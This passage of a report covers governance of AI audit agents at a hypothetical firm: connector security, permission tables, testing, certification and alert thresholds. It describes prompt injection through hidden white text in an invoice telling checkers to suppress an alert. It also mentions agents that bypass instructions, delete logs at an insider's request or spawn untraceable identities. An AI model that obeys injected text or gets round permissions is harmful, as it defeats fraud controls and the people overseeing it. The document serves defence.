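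Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard on which Willig and Schreyer base their audit agents. A program called an MCP server sits between the agent and the client's system and lists what the agent can use. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation project, describes three kinds of item: tools (functions the model can run), resources (data it can read) and prompts (reusable templates). At Tarnside, the auditor's server might offer tools to find an invoice and retrieve a supplier's history, while the finance department's server also offers a tool to hold a payment.

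Using MCP does not make a connection secure. Model Context Protocol (2025), the November 2025 version of the specification, made authorisation optional. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that many implementations did not verify identity, and those that did often failed to distinguish reading data from changing or deleting it. In one case the NSA describes, users of GitHub, a site for storing program code, gave MCP tools blanket access to their accounts. Compromised tools could then read private files and publish them in public areas.

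A later version of the protocol adds some useful controls. Every request must now carry the name of the tool in its header, according to the maintainers' July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and the server, can therefore block the payment-hold tool for the auditor's agent without interpreting the rest of the message. A tool can also stop partway and ask for confirmation. Whoever sets up the agent should make sure a person answers, because software on the agent's side could be set to answer automatically.

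The NSA warns that a server can gain new abilities after a user has approved it, often without further approval. Tarnside should keep the server on a fixed version and review its list of tools again before each update. The protocol also does not itself stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. If the connection fails just after the agent sends an approved £5,000 reversal, the agent's software may send it again, and the ledger could record it twice. Giving each request a unique reference lets the connector recognise and ignore the repeat.

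### Write down what the agent may do

An agent's authority is the set of actions it may take, with their limits and the approvals they need. The FRC recommends "scope and authority boundary rules", which define which actions a system can perform, which tools it may use, when it may repeat a step and when it needs human authorisation. The simplest form is three lists of actions: those the agent may take alone, those that need a person's approval first, and those it may never take.

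The rules should be specific enough to test. For example, every hold can be checked against the rule "The agent may hold a payment if the bank account differs from the one Tarnside last paid." A rule that the agent "may take reasonable steps to prevent fraud" leaves the agent to decide its own authority. People must write the rules. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, and that agents should be unable to change their own privileges.

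Written instructions are quicker to change than system permissions, but they are not enough to enforce these rules on their own, because a language model may not follow its instructions every time. The FRC describes models as probabilistic and not fully predictable, and recommends fixed rules to complement them. It also warns that a system may compress its original prompt to save space during a long task, gradually changing the prompt's meaning. An instruction never to release a payment could be lost this way after several hundred invoices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may bypass instructions to reach their goals.

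The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, which record network traffic. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. If its account had no right to delete logs, the request would have failed however persuasive it was.

Instructions are still necessary because an accounting system can prevent an agent from releasing payments but cannot determine whether a hold is justified. The instructions should guide the agent's judgment within limits that the software enforces. Hard limits also prevent the auditor's agent from stopping a fraudulent payment that it sees about to leave, and the money may go before anyone reads the alert.

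### Set expiry dates and name owners

Agents tend to keep access after they no longer need it. The agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the company reviewed only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions and approves payments. Detection is delayed because the activity appears in the log as a trusted agent's normal work.

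Time limits on access reduce this risk. The agent's login credentials can expire within hours, so stolen ones soon become useless. The permission to connect can end with the audit or after three months, whichever comes first. For powerful actions, the agencies recommend issuing credentials only when needed. They also advise checking permission at every request, because an agent checked only at start-up may keep using access after it has been withdrawn.

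Access with an expiry date can lapse without anyone noticing. If the agent's permission expires on a Friday evening and nobody notices until Tuesday morning, the agent misses Monday's 2,000 invoices. The owner should get a warning before the expiry date, and the agent's software should report a failed connection rather than a day with no errors.

SSON's *AI Agents*, an article for managers of shared business services, recommends two named owners for each agent, one from the business and one technical. These owners approve the agent's purpose, review its access and decide when to retire it. If the agent belongs to an external auditor, Tarnside also needs an owner of its own, with authority to cut the connection without asking the audit firm.

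Agents may create new identities that nobody owns. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a hypothetical agent that starts hundreds of software components, each with its own identity, which disappear before anyone can review them. Tarnside's agents should not have permission to create accounts, and any temporary component should have an identity that can be traced to a registered agent.

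### Powers that add up across systems

Under segregation of duties, companies divide a transaction among several people so that nobody can both commit a fraud and conceal it. At Tarnside, the clerk who changes a supplier's bank details is not allowed to approve payments. Accounting software can enforce this by preventing one user from holding both permissions, but it usually checks only the permissions within its own system.

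*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), an article from the accounting firm PwC, describes a technology company with an agent in each of four systems. One agent closes sales, another records the revenue, a third buys outside services to fulfil the contracts, and a fourth updates sales staff's commission. Each agent has suitable permissions in its own system. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 cases in which the commission exceeded what the company earned on the sale after paying for the outside services. The article does not name the company or present the case as a documented incident, so it is best treated as an illustration.

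According to PwC, this happened because nobody had examined the agents' combined powers. A basic check was also missing. A rule comparing commission with the profit on the sale, applied before payment, would have caught all 87 cases even with the agents' permissions unchanged. A company needs to review agents' combined powers as well as set rules like this, because such a rule catches only the problems that someone has thought of.

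An agent's combined powers could do more direct harm at Tarnside. Suppose the finance department's agent can correct bank details in the supplier database and release held payments in the payment system. Each power is useful, and neither system would report a conflict. Together, the two powers would let anyone who controlled the agent send a supplier's money to another account. The way to find such combinations is to list the agent's powers across all systems on one page and ask what transaction it could complete without help from a person.

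Splitting the work between two agents helps only if the second independently checks the first one's work. The agencies suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", the agent that takes actions. But if the Actuator accepts whatever the Reader sends, anyone who controls the Reader controls both. For Tarnside, it is simpler to let the agent hold payments but leave their release and all changes to bank details to people. Holding a payment by mistake delays an honest supplier, but the money may be impossible to recover if a payment is wrongly released.

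### An invoice that contains instructions

Suppose the false packaging invoice for £5,000 contains an extra sentence in white text on a white background. People do not see it, but software extracts it with the rest of the text. The sentence, addressed to automated checkers, states that Tarnside's finance director has confirmed the new bank account by telephone and that no alert is necessary.

This attack is called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the invoice as a single stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into an ordinary form and the database ran it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber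 Security Centre calls them "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack rather than wait for a fix.

Narrow permissions limit the impact of injected instructions and are the main defence against an instruction to release a payment. The NCSC's advice, as SecurityBrief UK reports it, includes controlling which systems the AI can reach and what actions it can trigger. But permissions don't protect against the instruction in the white text, which is only to keep quiet, because an agent with read-only access could still obey it.

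The best protection against a suppressed alert is to deny the model the power to suppress it. Ordinary software can compare the bank account on the invoice with the last one Tarnside paid and raise an alert whenever they differ. The model may add an explanation, but it cannot cancel the alert. The agent may use text that an outsider could have written to raise an alert, but never to dismiss one. A supplier's email stating that two similar invoices are for separate deliveries would go to a person along with the alert. A rental contract from Tarnside's own files could explain a repeated monthly payment, provided that suppliers cannot add files there. This rule causes more false alarms, because most suppliers' explanations are true.

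A stricter design keeps the invoice's text away from the main agent. A separate model with no tools reads the invoice and returns only its number, date, amount and bank account. Ordinary software then rejects any value in the wrong format, so no field can carry a hidden sentence. But the agent would also lose the free text that made a language model useful, such as the explanation that 1047/A replaces INV-1047. The Record describes a similar trade-off in a defence that the NCSC's author discussed, and reports that the defence's proposer admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

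Other defences are worth adding but less dependable. Filters can search for text that resembles instructions. An attacker can reword the text to avoid them, but a genuine invoice should not contain hidden instructions to software, so anything a filter finds deserves an alert. The NSA recommends restricting outgoing connections to approved addresses, which would stop an injected request from sending Tarnside's price list to any other address. It also describes an attack in which a connector's description of its tools was harmless at installation but changed to a malicious one after the second use, which is another reason to keep connector versions fixed.

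Some risk remains after all of this, and the agencies' general advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out most continuous audit, since supplier bank details are sensitive and stopping payments is not low-risk. An agent that reads an overnight copy with few fields and cannot write to the client's systems comes closest to following the advice. A finance department that lets its agent hold payments accepts more risk, and its managers should record why.

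### Permissions for Tarnside's invoice agents

The table lists the permissions for both agents, assuming that Tarnside is still privately owned and that an unconnected supplier provides the finance department's agent.

| Access or action | External auditor's agent | Finance department's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase ledger, orders and delivery notes | Read an overnight copy | Read live |
| Supplier records and their history | Read an overnight copy, without fields the tests do not use | Read live |
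| Emails from suppliers | Read copies from the shared mailbox | Read the shared mailbox |
| Payroll, staff inboxes and online banking | No access | No access |
| Report a problem | Suspected fraud to the finance director at once; other errors through the audit team's periodic report | Alone, to the accounts team |
| Draft a reversal | Alone, for the audit team to review and propose to managers | Alone |
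| Post a reversal | Never | With a person's approval |
| Hold a payment | Never | Alone, up to a daily cap |
| Release a payment or change bank details | Never | Never |
| Dismiss an alert raised by a fixed rule | Never | Never |
| Send messages outside the approved addresses | Never | Never |
| Create accounts, change its own permissions or alter logs | Never | Never |
| Identity | Own account on the copy; none on live systems | Own account on each system |
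| Expiry of access | End of the audit or three months, whichever is sooner | Three months, unless the owners renew it |
| Owners | A partner and a technical lead at the audit firm; the finance director at Tarnside | The head of accounts payable and an IT manager |

For each action marked "never" in the table, the person setting up the agent should try the action from the agent's account and confirm that the system refuses it. If only the agent's instructions prevent the action, the permission still needs to be removed.

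## Testing the agent before it is connected and while it runs

Trying each forbidden action shows what the agent's account cannot do, but not whether the agent can tell a wrong invoice from a valid one. Tests of that ability should start where a failure would do the least harm. The agent works first on old invoices, then on errors that testers have planted, then on cases with no clear answer. After that it checks new invoices alongside human auditors, with no effect on Tarnside, and finally a few audit teams start to use it. The audit firm runs these tests on its own agent, and Tarnside can run the same sequence on the finance department's agent.

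### Old invoices with known errors

Tarnside gives the testers a copy of last year's invoices and a list of the errors that staff, auditors and suppliers found in them. The testers run the agent on each day's invoices in order, then count the errors it missed and the alerts it raised about valid invoices.

The agent must see the records as they stood on each day. If the ledger already shows a reversal against invoice 1047/A, the agent can read the answer instead of working it out. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents in finance, addresses the same problem in investment decisions by dating every record by its public release and hiding anything released after the day of the decision. Tarnside would have to do the same with supplier records, emails and ledger entries, which takes more work than exporting one file.

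A list of known errors contains only the ones somebody noticed. Suppose people found 1,500 of last year's 2,500 wrong invoices, and the agent finds 1,450 of those. It scores 97%, but that score leaves out the other 1,000, which are probably harder to spot. Some of the agent's apparent false alarms will also be real errors from those 1,000, so a person has to check each one before counting it against the agent.

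### Planted errors

Testers can avoid this problem by adding errors to the copy themselves, because they then know the right answer for each one. They can also include cases that Tarnside rarely sees, such as an invoice with hidden instructions to the software. They should never add errors to the live ledger, where someone might pay a planted invoice.

Planted errors can be too easy to find. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, took the annual financial statements of 43 large US companies, changed one figure in each test copy, and asked language models whether the statements were consistent. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, found all 62 errors in the main sample. But some changed figures stood out, such as one that went from $532 million to $534.66 million in statements that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the changed figures to match the rest, the same model found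 only 79% of the errors.

A tester at Tarnside could make the same mistake by copying 300 invoices and adding "/A" to every number. An agent that only looked for "/A" would get full marks. The planted duplicates should therefore vary in the way real ones do, and the copy should include some valid invoices with "/A" in their numbers. The people who write the agent's instructions should not see the test set, or they may tailor the instructions to those errors.

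### Cases the agent should pass to a person

Sometimes the records don't show whether something is wrong. Tarnside might have two £5,000 invoices from one supplier, a week apart, and only one delivery note. The second invoice could be a duplicate, or the warehouse could have lost the second delivery note. The agent should report that it cannot tell and refer the case to a person. An FRC worked example describes a firm that tests whether a contract-review tool does this by giving it deliberately ambiguous contracts. Testers should also count how often the agent refers clear cases, since an agent that referred every case would pass this test without saving any work.

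Panda's results show that a model can mistake missing information for an error. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, added up Cisco's cash, inventory and money owed by customers and got $18.2 billion. Because the company reported current assets of $35.0 billion, the model called the difference an error. The remaining $16.8 billion was in assets that the shortened statement didn't list. The model raised false alarms on 41 of the 43 correct statements, and in 39 of them its arithmetic was right but the difference was harmless. This was partly due to the prompt, which gave the model a checklist of simple subtotals, and Panda does not claim that other prompts would produce the same result.

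The equivalent at Tarnside would be an agent that assumes goods were not delivered whenever it can't find the delivery note. If the data connector failed to retrieve one note in 50, the agent could raise 40 false alarms a day. The test set therefore needs valid invoices whose documents are missing for innocent reasons.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent checks 300 valid invoices, chosen at random, and raises no false alarms. If it normally raised false alarms on 1% of valid invoices, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, and at higher rates the chance would be smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Tarnside receives 1,990 valid invoices a day, so a 1% rate would mean about 20 false alarms a day, twice the number of wrong invoices.

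As a rule of thumb, if a test produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of items tested. To show that the agent raises less than one false alarm a day, testers would need to run it on about 6,000 valid invoices, three days' worth at Tarnside, without a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on Panda's 43 correct statements, but by a slightly more cautious formula its true rate could still be as high as 8.2%.

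Missed errors are harder to measure because errors are rare. An agent that catches all of 60 planted errors could still miss 5% of errors in general. At Tarnside that would be 125 wrong invoices a year, worth £625,000. To lower that figure to 1%, the agent would have to catch all of 300 errors. Tarnside would need 30 working days to receive that many real ones, and nobody would know for certain which invoices they were.

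This arithmetic assumes that the test invoices resemble those the agent will process later and that each is a separate trial. Three hundred invoices from a single supplier are closer to one trial than to 300. Running the same 300 invoices five times shows whether the agent gives consistent answers, but it does not turn them into 1,500 separate trials. Peng and colleagues ran every combination of model and agent software three times, and for some combinations the standard deviation of the audit score was more than four percentage points.

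### Published benchmarks

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Panda describes AuditBench as a set of financial statements with planted errors, which models must find using transactions and journal entries. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar task, but also requires the model to explain each error, cite the relevant accounting standard and correct the statement. Panda's FinVerBench covers only consistency within the statements. The audit part of Herculean tests complete agents, which must find a figure in a company's filing and recalculate it from its components.

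| Benchmark | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, from 2023 | Both models judged every statement correctly as right or wrong; GPT-4 completed the whole task for 4% of statements with one error |
| FinVerBench, May 2026 | 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 2026 | Nine models raised false alarms on 95–100% of correct statements |
| Herculean, audit part, revised October 2026 | Six models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each in five kinds of agent software | The best combination answered 54.7% of 67 cases correctly |

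The GPT-4 scores are out of date, but they show why testers should score detection and correction separately. GPT-4 detected every faulty statement but identified the incorrect entry in only 74% of those with a single error. An agent with similar results could raise useful alerts and still draft reversals for the wrong entries.

Two models from 2023 raised no false alarms while most of the newer ones raised them constantly, probably because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues gave the models transactions to compare with the statements, whereas Panda gave them shortened statements and a checklist. A false alarm rate from either test is therefore a poor guide to the rate at Tarnside.

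Panda also tried a conventional program with 15 fixed accounting checks. On the main sample, it raised no false alarms and caught about half of the errors. With 30 checks, it caught every error in the full collection but also flagged every correct statement, because many of the added checks relied on figures missing from the shortened statements. An audit firm could reasonably use fixed rules for relationships that always hold and the model for the rest.

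The Herculean scores are the most recent of these and the closest to an audit agent's work, since the agents had to choose their own tools and steps. Most failures were calculation errors. Some agents also failed by submitting answers in an invalid format, which ordinary software can detect. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so today's best agents would probably score higher.

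All these benchmarks use the financial statements or filings of large companies. They can help an audit firm choose which models to try, but they cannot replace the firm's own tests because none includes supplier emails or a stream of new invoices.

### Running alongside human auditors

In the next stage, the agent reads Tarnside's new invoices from the overnight copy while the auditors carry out their usual tests. Its alerts go only to the testers. If an alert points to a real fraud, a person should check it and the firm should report it at once, as it would outside a trial. The auditors should finish their own work before they see the agent's results. Otherwise, the comparison will partly measure how far they agreed with the agent.

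The human results are not an answer key, since people miss errors too. But the overlap between two searches gives an estimate of what both missed. In the earlier example, Tarnside's nightly search caught four duplicates a day and the agent six, with three found by both. The search therefore found half of the agent's six. If it finds half of all duplicates, and it found four, there must be eight in total:

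estimated total = (found by the search × found by the agent) ÷ found by both = (4 × 6) ÷ 3 = 8

Together they found seven, which leaves one that both missed. The estimate needs several weeks of data to be reliable, and it assumes the two searches miss errors for unrelated reasons. If both overlook the same difficult duplicates, the true total is higher.

### KPMG's trial on a FTSE 250 company

In 2026 KPMG's UK firm made this kind of comparison on the whole audit of a UK-listed company, in a trial called Project Exponential. Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants spent four months building a system of more than 100 agents. According to Umesh, the agents took part in every phase of the audit. They gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. KPMG carried out its normal audit of the company at the same time and did not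 use the agents' work to sign off the accounts, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*.

Cath Burnet, KPMG UK's head of audit, said the agents' results matched the normal audit "in most cases". In *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*, Ingham (2026) reports that Burnet also said the agents provided deeper insights because they digested large datasets much faster than people, and that they asked better questions in some areas. But an auditor had to step in when one agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. Staff also set the agents' objectives, supplied information from earlier audits, and reviewed the work throughout.

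These results are encouraging, but they all come from the firm that built the system, and the press reports give no error counts. "In most cases" could mean 60% or 99%. It would help to know how many problems the agents found that the auditors missed, how many the agents missed, and how many false alarms they raised. Agreement with the human team is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agents had information from previous audits and both sides could have missed the same error.

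The agents in the trial reviewed one company's financial statements, and none of the reports describes a live connection to its systems, so the trial did not test continuous operation. An agent at Tarnside would have to handle 250 days of new invoices, failed connections and changes to its own software. The reports also don't describe any corrections to the company's records. Independence rules would have barred KPMG from testing corrections on a listed client, so evidence about them will have to come mainly from agents that companies run for themselves.

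KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits before it considers wider use. Even if none of the 20 had a serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as one audit in seven, by the same reasoning as for the 300 invoices. Burnet has cautioned that few companies have clean enough data for AI on this scale. Burnet also did not think the technology could yet handle thousands of audits (Kobie, 2026, *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*).

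According to AB magazine, PwC has also run AI through a full audit in parallel with its staff and expects to have an AI-integrated process in place for 2026 audits. KPMG's US firm planned a narrower pilot, in which agents that direct other agents would work on physical assets and revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026).

### Limited release and certification

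If the parallel run goes well, the audit firm can release the agent to a few teams. The FRC notes that such teams often still carry out the alternative procedures in full, because the firm may not have finished its training and guidance. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) of how the six largest UK audit firms approve their software reports that some firms hold their pilots on lower-risk audits of companies that are not public interest entities. Tarnside would suit such a pilot. Its finance department could also introduce its own agent gradually, starting with alerts only and then letting it hold payments to a few suppliers.

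Certification is a firm's approval of a tool for a particular use. Many firms certify their tools because UK quality management rules require them to have systems that give reasonable assurance that their audits meet professional standards. The FRC's guidance treats the tool and its use as a single unit. For example, a firm might certify its agent to check supplier invoices for duplicates and changed bank details, using an overnight copy of the client's data. That certificate would not cover payroll or a live connection. A broader certificate would save the firm from repeating the process, but it would need more testing.

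Certification usually covers the tool's inputs, design and outputs. A firm that buys a language model normally cannot inspect its training data, so testing its outputs matters more than it would for ordinary software. The FRC suggests testing normal use, unusual cases, a diverse range of cases, and known weaknesses such as overconfidence.

The FRC sets no pass mark, because the acceptable error rate depends on what people will check afterwards. In one example, a tool summarises board minutes that the auditor will read anyway, so the firm can tolerate more mistakes. In the contract-review example, nobody rechecks each contract, so the firm has to rely on the test results. Tarnside's agent combines the two situations, because a person sees each alert and can reject a false one, but nobody looks again at an invoice the agent has passed. The firm should therefore set a much stricter limit for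 missed errors than for false alerts.

A stricter limit can still allow some errors. The FRC accepts that a firm may use a less reliable procedure if it reduces audit risk by more than the alternatives. For example, an agent that reads all 500,000 invoices but misses one in ten of the wrong ones may be more useful than a perfect check of 60 invoices.

A certificate from the firm's head office does not show that Tarnside's data is complete. In the 2025 review, the FRC found that firms left each audit team to check the data going into a tool. Teams that build or heavily adapt a tool for one client usually have to certify it themselves and keep the evidence in the audit file. If the Tarnside audit team rewrote the agent's duplicate test, the original certificate might no longer be enough.

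### When to certify the agent again

The FRC lists several reasons to recertify a tool:

- an update materially changes its performance
- the firm wants to use it for something materially different
- users observe faults
- auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies change
- a set period has passed.

An agent needs to be retested whenever its model is updated, because a newer model is not always better at a given task. In Panda's test, Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on the 43 correct statements, whereas the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all 43 with the same prompt.

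Changing the software around the model can matter just as much. Peng and colleagues found that agents using DeepSeek-V3.2 scored from 15.9% to 46.8% on the audit cases, depending on the agent software. The firm should therefore treat the model, agent software, instructions and connectors as parts of the certified tool, and record the version of each.

Before an update goes live, testers can run the old and new versions on the same invoices and compare the results item by item. This matters because two versions might each miss six of 300 planted errors but not the same six, and missing six changes of bank details is much more serious than missing six £50 duplicates. Some of the planted errors should be new, since the designers may have learned from the old ones.

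A new use is easy to overlook when the software stays the same. If Tarnside began buying from German suppliers, the agent would have to read German invoices, which nobody had tested it on. Holding payments is also a new use for an agent that has so far only raised alerts.

In 2024, when the FRC gathered information for its review, most firms recertified a tool only after a change, and they generally relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice when recertification was needed. Two firms required that person to confirm every year whether anything significant had changed. One firm recertified every tool at least once every three years. Three years is a sensible limit for a stable data routine but too long for an agent built on a language model, given that GPT-4 was new in 2023 and is now outdated.

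### Monitoring the agent in use

The same review found that none of the six firms formally measured how its automated tools affected audit quality. For monitoring, they mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing. Usage figures can show that a tool is convenient, but auditors may keep using a convenient tool that misses errors.

The finding predates most audit agents. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that the firms supplied their information in the second quarter of 2024 and that the review excluded generative AI. The FRC said that firms had begun to modernise their monitoring since the review started, according to a press report republished on caalley, a website for Indian accountants. The FRC's March 2026 guidance suggests monitoring the quality and consistency of a tool's outputs,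 its patterns of failure, any unexpected behaviour, and the effect on audit quality. The guidance does not report how many firms now do so.

Rechecking a random sample of the invoices that Tarnside's agent has passed is a very inefficient way to monitor it. If the agent misses two of the ten wrong invoices each day, only about one in 1,000 of the invoices it passes is wrong. A person who rechecked 20 a day, at ten minutes each, would find a missed error about once every 50 working days, after more than 160 hours of work.

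Planting errors is much more efficient than random checks. The audit firm could add five to the overnight copy each day, or 100 in a month of 20 working days, and remove them before anyone uses the results. If it certified the agent on the basis of a 2% miss rate for such errors, it should expect about two misses a month. If the rate had not changed, six or more misses would occur in fewer than 2% of months, so six would be a reasonable trigger for recertification. For changed bank details, a firm might decide that one miss is enough. Random checks are still worth doing on a small scale, because they can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

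The firm should also run the agent on the same reference set of invoices every week. If its score falls, the agent has changed, perhaps because the model's provider updated it without notice. The firm should then stop relying on the agent until it has found the cause and repeated the certification tests. If the score holds steady but the agent does worse on new invoices, the change is more likely to be at Tarnside. For example, a large supplier may have started using a new invoice format. The testers then need to add examples of the change to the reference set.

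## Setting alerts that people can keep up with

An agent can pass its tests and still fail in use if it sends more alerts than people have time to check. Tarnside has to decide how suspicious an invoice must look before the agent raises an alert, what the alert should contain, and who should receive it.

### Where alerts come from

An alert can come from a fixed rule, a statistical score, a language model's assessment or a mix of these. A rule such as "same supplier and same amount within 60 days" gives a yes or a no. A statistical score measures how unusual an item is. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the records at random and gives a high score to any record that ends up alone after only a few splits. An £80,000 invoice from a supplier that normally bills £500 would score highly, though it may be valid. A language model can read the invoice and the emails around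 it and assess whether they explain the unusual amount.

Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditCopilot*, compared these methods on 5,000 synthetic ledger entries, of which 50 were anomalies.

| Method | Anomalies found, of 50 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that auditors use on ledger entries | 50 | 942 |
| Isolation forest | 50 | 169 |
| Mistral 8B, a small language model | 48 | 12 |
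| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 711 |

The best language model raised far fewer false alarms than the rules, but a larger model from the same company raised almost as many as the rules. Whether an agent uses rules or a language model therefore doesn't reliably predict how many alerts it will raise.

Combining methods can greatly reduce false alarms. On a real company's ledger, the model Gemma 7B raised 1,973 false alarms without the isolation forest's result in its prompt and only 32 with it, but the number of entries it missed rose from 34 to 73. The same addition did not help Llama 3.1 8B, whose false alarms rose slightly. Nobody knew which entries in the real ledger were wrong, so Kadir and colleagues used the output of fixed rules as the answer key. This part of the test therefore partly measures agreement with those rules.

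Tarnside already needs a fixed rule for changed bank accounts, which the model cannot override. It can use a score or a model to choose which of the other invoices a person should review.

### What an alert should contain

The recipient should be able to reach a decision without repeating the agent's search. For the second packaging invoice, 1047/A, the alert might read as follows:

| Part | Content |
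|---|---|
| Item | Invoice 1047/A, £5,000, due for payment on Friday |
| Test failed | Same supplier, goods and amount as INV-1047, booked a week earlier |
| Sources | Both invoices, the order, the only delivery note, the supplier's email |
| Confidence | 30 of the last 50 alerts from this test were real duplicates |
| Proposed step | Ask the warehouse whether a second delivery arrived; if not, reverse 1047/A |

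The line in an alert that states the agent's confidence needs the most care. The FRC warns that people may misread the certainty or scope of an AI tool's output even when the output is sound. If a language model writes "92% confident", that number is generated like the rest of the text and may have little to do with how often the model is right. The agent's track record is easier to interpret and check. The alert should also state the limits of the search, for example that the agent looked back only 60 days.

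An alert's source documents matter more than the agent's explanation. Kadir and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not match what drove its decision, even if auditors find them useful. A clerk who can open both invoices can check them directly without having to trust the agent's account.

### Choosing between a loose and a strict setting

Suppose Tarnside's finance department tries its agent at two settings on a normal day, with ten wrong invoices and 1,990 valid ones.

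| | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices found | 9 | 7 |
| Valid invoices flagged | 40 (2%) | 10 (0.5%) |
| Total alerts | 49 | 17 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 18% | 41% |
| Review time at ten minutes each | 8 hours 10 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Wrong invoices missed | 1 | 3 |

Most alerts are false at both settings. Valid invoices outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1, so flagging even a small share of the valid ones produces more false alerts than correct ones.

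The strict setting looks more efficient, but the averages hide the choice Tarnside actually faces. Moving from strict to loose adds 32 alerts and finds two more wrong invoices. The move is worthwhile if

2 × cost of a miss > 32 × cost of a review

or, dividing by two, if a miss costs more than 16 reviews. If a reviewer costs £30 an hour, a ten-minute review costs £5 and the break-even point is £80.

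A missed invoice for £5,000 may cost less than that, since suppliers often return duplicate payments when someone notices them. If Tarnside eventually recovers 90% of the money, the average loss is £500, which is still far above £80. The loose setting would add £160 a day in review time and save £1,000.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single invoice. Reviewing it costs R. Leaving it alone costs L if it is wrong, and the chance of that is p. The agent should therefore raise an alert when

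p × L > R, or p > R ÷ L

With R at £5 and L at £500, an invoice is worth reviewing if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. For a £100 invoice with the same recovery rate, L is only £10, so the chance would have to exceed 50%. For a £50,000 invoice, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Since one invoice in 200 (0.5%) is wrong, Tarnside should check every invoice of that size. A single cut-off for all invoices would waste time on small ones and miss errors in large ones.

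This rule assumes people check the last alert of the day as carefully as the first. ISACA's *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management* warns that an overloaded auditor may miss a fraudulent transaction among the alarms. If tired reviewers at Tarnside wrongly dismissed a quarter of the nine real errors, they would catch fewer than seven. The loose setting would then do worse than the strict one, despite costing nearly three times as much.

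The rule also assumes that staff have time to review the alerts. If Tarnside can spare six hours a day, its staff can review 36 alerts. Since 49 arrive each day, the queue grows by 13 a day and reaches 260 after 20 working days. Anyone who reviews the oldest alerts first is then more than seven days behind, and many of the payments have already been made. Until Tarnside adds staff or tightens the alert setting, reviewers should start with the highest p × L among the payments due soonest.

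### What research on alert overload has found

Researchers use the word "exception" for an item that a system flags, and they have struggled with the number of exceptions for about thirty years. Perols and Murthy (2011), in *Information Fusion in Continuous Assurance*, looked at the published accounts of working continuous audit systems and found the same complaint in each, that the software detected anomalies well but flagged more than its users could process.

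One of those systems was a pilot at the German engineering group Siemens. In *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018, first published in 2006), Alles, Brennan and colleagues call preventing "alarm floods" a critical task. They arranged the alarms in a hierarchy and chose recipients by role. Siemens's auditors could also switch off whole groups of controls. Perols and Murthy object that switching controls off loses information, because a control that somebody thought worth monitoring may still find something.

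The most useful figures come from Sweden's government pensions agency. Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, used the employment records of 131,039 people, 6,538 of which contained an error that someone had later corrected. They trained a statistical model to estimate the probability that each record contained an error, tested it on records held back from training, and varied the probability threshold for flagging a record. The counts below the first row are calculated from the percentages they report.

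| Flag if probability is at least | Records flagged | Share right | Share of known errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,612 | 73% | 18% |
| 30% | about 3,600 | 53% | 29% |
| 20% | about 9,300 | 36% | 51% |
| 10% | about 17,600 | 26% | 70% |

Lowering the cut-off from 20% to 10% adds about 8,300 records, and only 15% of those are errors. An auditor who went by the 26% average would overestimate how many errors the extra work would find. Like Tarnside's rule, the one Svanberg and colleagues give puts the cut-off at the point where following up an item costs as much as detecting an error is worth. They did not have the agency's figures for that cost or value, so they could not say which cut-off was best.

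Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real errors that nobody had corrected. The model also processed a complete register at once, which is easier than checking new transactions as they arrive while the business changes. The method also needs many past errors to learn from. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 known errors and an error rate above 1%, and advise against the method when the rate is below 0.5%. Tarnside has enough examples, with 1,500 known errors from last year, but its error rate of 0.5% is below the recommended level. Fraud is rarer still, which is another reason to keep a fixed rule for changed bank accounts.

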